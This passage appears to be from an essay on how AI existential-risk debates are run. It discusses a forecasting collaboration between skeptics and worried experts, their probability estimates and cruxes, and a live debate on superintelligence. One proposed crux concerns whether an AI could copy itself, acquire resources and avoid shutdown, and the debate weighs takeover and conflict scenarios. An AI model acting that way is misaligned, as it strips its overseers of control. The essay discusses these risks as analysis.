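The organisers recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried group 31. The skeptics began by reading essays on the dangers of AI, so nobody had to explain the basic case from the beginning, as Yudkowsky did with Wolfram. Participants then argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a one-hour video call with someone from the other side. The organisers asked them to summarise each other's views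 before looking for cruxes, and moderators led about 35 of the calls.

The organisers also defined the outcome much more precisely than the Munk motion did. An "existential catastrophe" meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. A disaster that killed billions but allowed people to recover would not count.

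By the end, the groups had hardly changed their estimates. The skeptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six people in the worried group lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after GPT-4, not because a skeptic had persuaded them.

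They did learn a great deal about why they disagreed. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI was dangerous was about timing. Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent for the skeptics and 88 percent for the worried group. They also gave fairly similar chances, 30 and 40 percent respectively, that AI would do humanity very serious harm within a thousand years. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the skeptics' median answer was 2450 and the worried group's was 2045.

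The two groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. The skeptics expected the world to change slowly and doubted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from the observation that other species have often died out when a more intelligent one arrived. Neither starting point is specific to AI, which may be why arguments about AI did so little to change them.

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes that people could check by 2030. One of the best was whether evaluators would find an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. As an example of a useful question for a skeptic, the report describes someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and the chance of seeing a warning sign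 at 20 percent. She would raise her estimate of catastrophe to about 3.4 percent if the sign appeared and lower it to 0.4 percent if it didn't. Even the higher estimate would be far below those of the worried group.

Events have since tested one of the forecasts that the two camps made before the project. In a 2022 tournament by the same institute, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and AI experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, five years earlier than the experts expected and ten years earlier than the superforecasters did. The skeptics could reasonably trust their assumption of slow change less, although a mathematics result is only weak evidence about extinction risk.

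Scientists who try this kind of collaboration in other fields seem to change their minds more often. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of participants, about 34 percent of the answers were that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 percent that no one had, and 41 percent that it was complicated. Participants rarely abandoned their theories, but they often learned when each theory held. Those scientists could run an experiment together. Nobody can do that with human extinction, so participants in the AI project had to argue about distant events using indirect evidence.

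Eight weeks of work produced agreed definitions, fair summaries and a list of cruxes with numbers attached, clarifying far more than any debate in the table. But it is a poor substitute for a podcast because few people will read the long report and the participants were anonymous. A host could borrow the easiest parts by asking guests to read something beforehand, define the outcome and summarise each other's case before replying.

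### When the audience can end the argument

Shapira tried a faster format in a live debate at a conference in Berkeley on 6 June 2026 (Shapira, 2026). He defended three claims for 15 minutes each: that "godlike" AI is coming soon, that people won't align the first superintelligences, and that even aligned ones would lead to a deadly conflict. Challengers came up one at a time, and the producer called the next one when half the audience had raised their flags.

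The format limited repetition but also interrupted answers. Ten turns took about 33 minutes, an average of just over three minutes each. One challenger, Ishan, said he saw no good evidence that AIs would naturally end up killing people. Shapira began to explain why he could make the same kind of argument about life before it appeared on Earth, but the flags went up and ended the exchange before he finished.

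Challengers did get Shapira to define some of his terms. When one asked what "soon" meant, he said within ten years, but he would still call 2050 pretty soon. A person could therefore expect superintelligence decades later than he does and still agree with the claim. The challenger thought 20 years was possible, and the two found they had little left to argue about.

The best exchange came under the third claim, because several challengers pressed the same objection. William argued that if the first superintelligence was aligned and had a lead of a month or more, it would stop dangerous rivals before any conflict began. Shapira replied that his own claim assumed several centres of power. Ishan then asked how such a world could come about. Marius told Shapira that he hadn't answered William properly and couldn't simply assume many rivals when his argument for doom depended on them.

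Shapira said he meant at least five powerful groups, possibly 5,000, each with a superintelligence that obeyed it. He had included the claim for people who believed developers would solve alignment. Marius asked whether one company would probably win the race instead, and whether self-improving AI would widen its lead. Shapira said he hadn't thought about it and could go either way.
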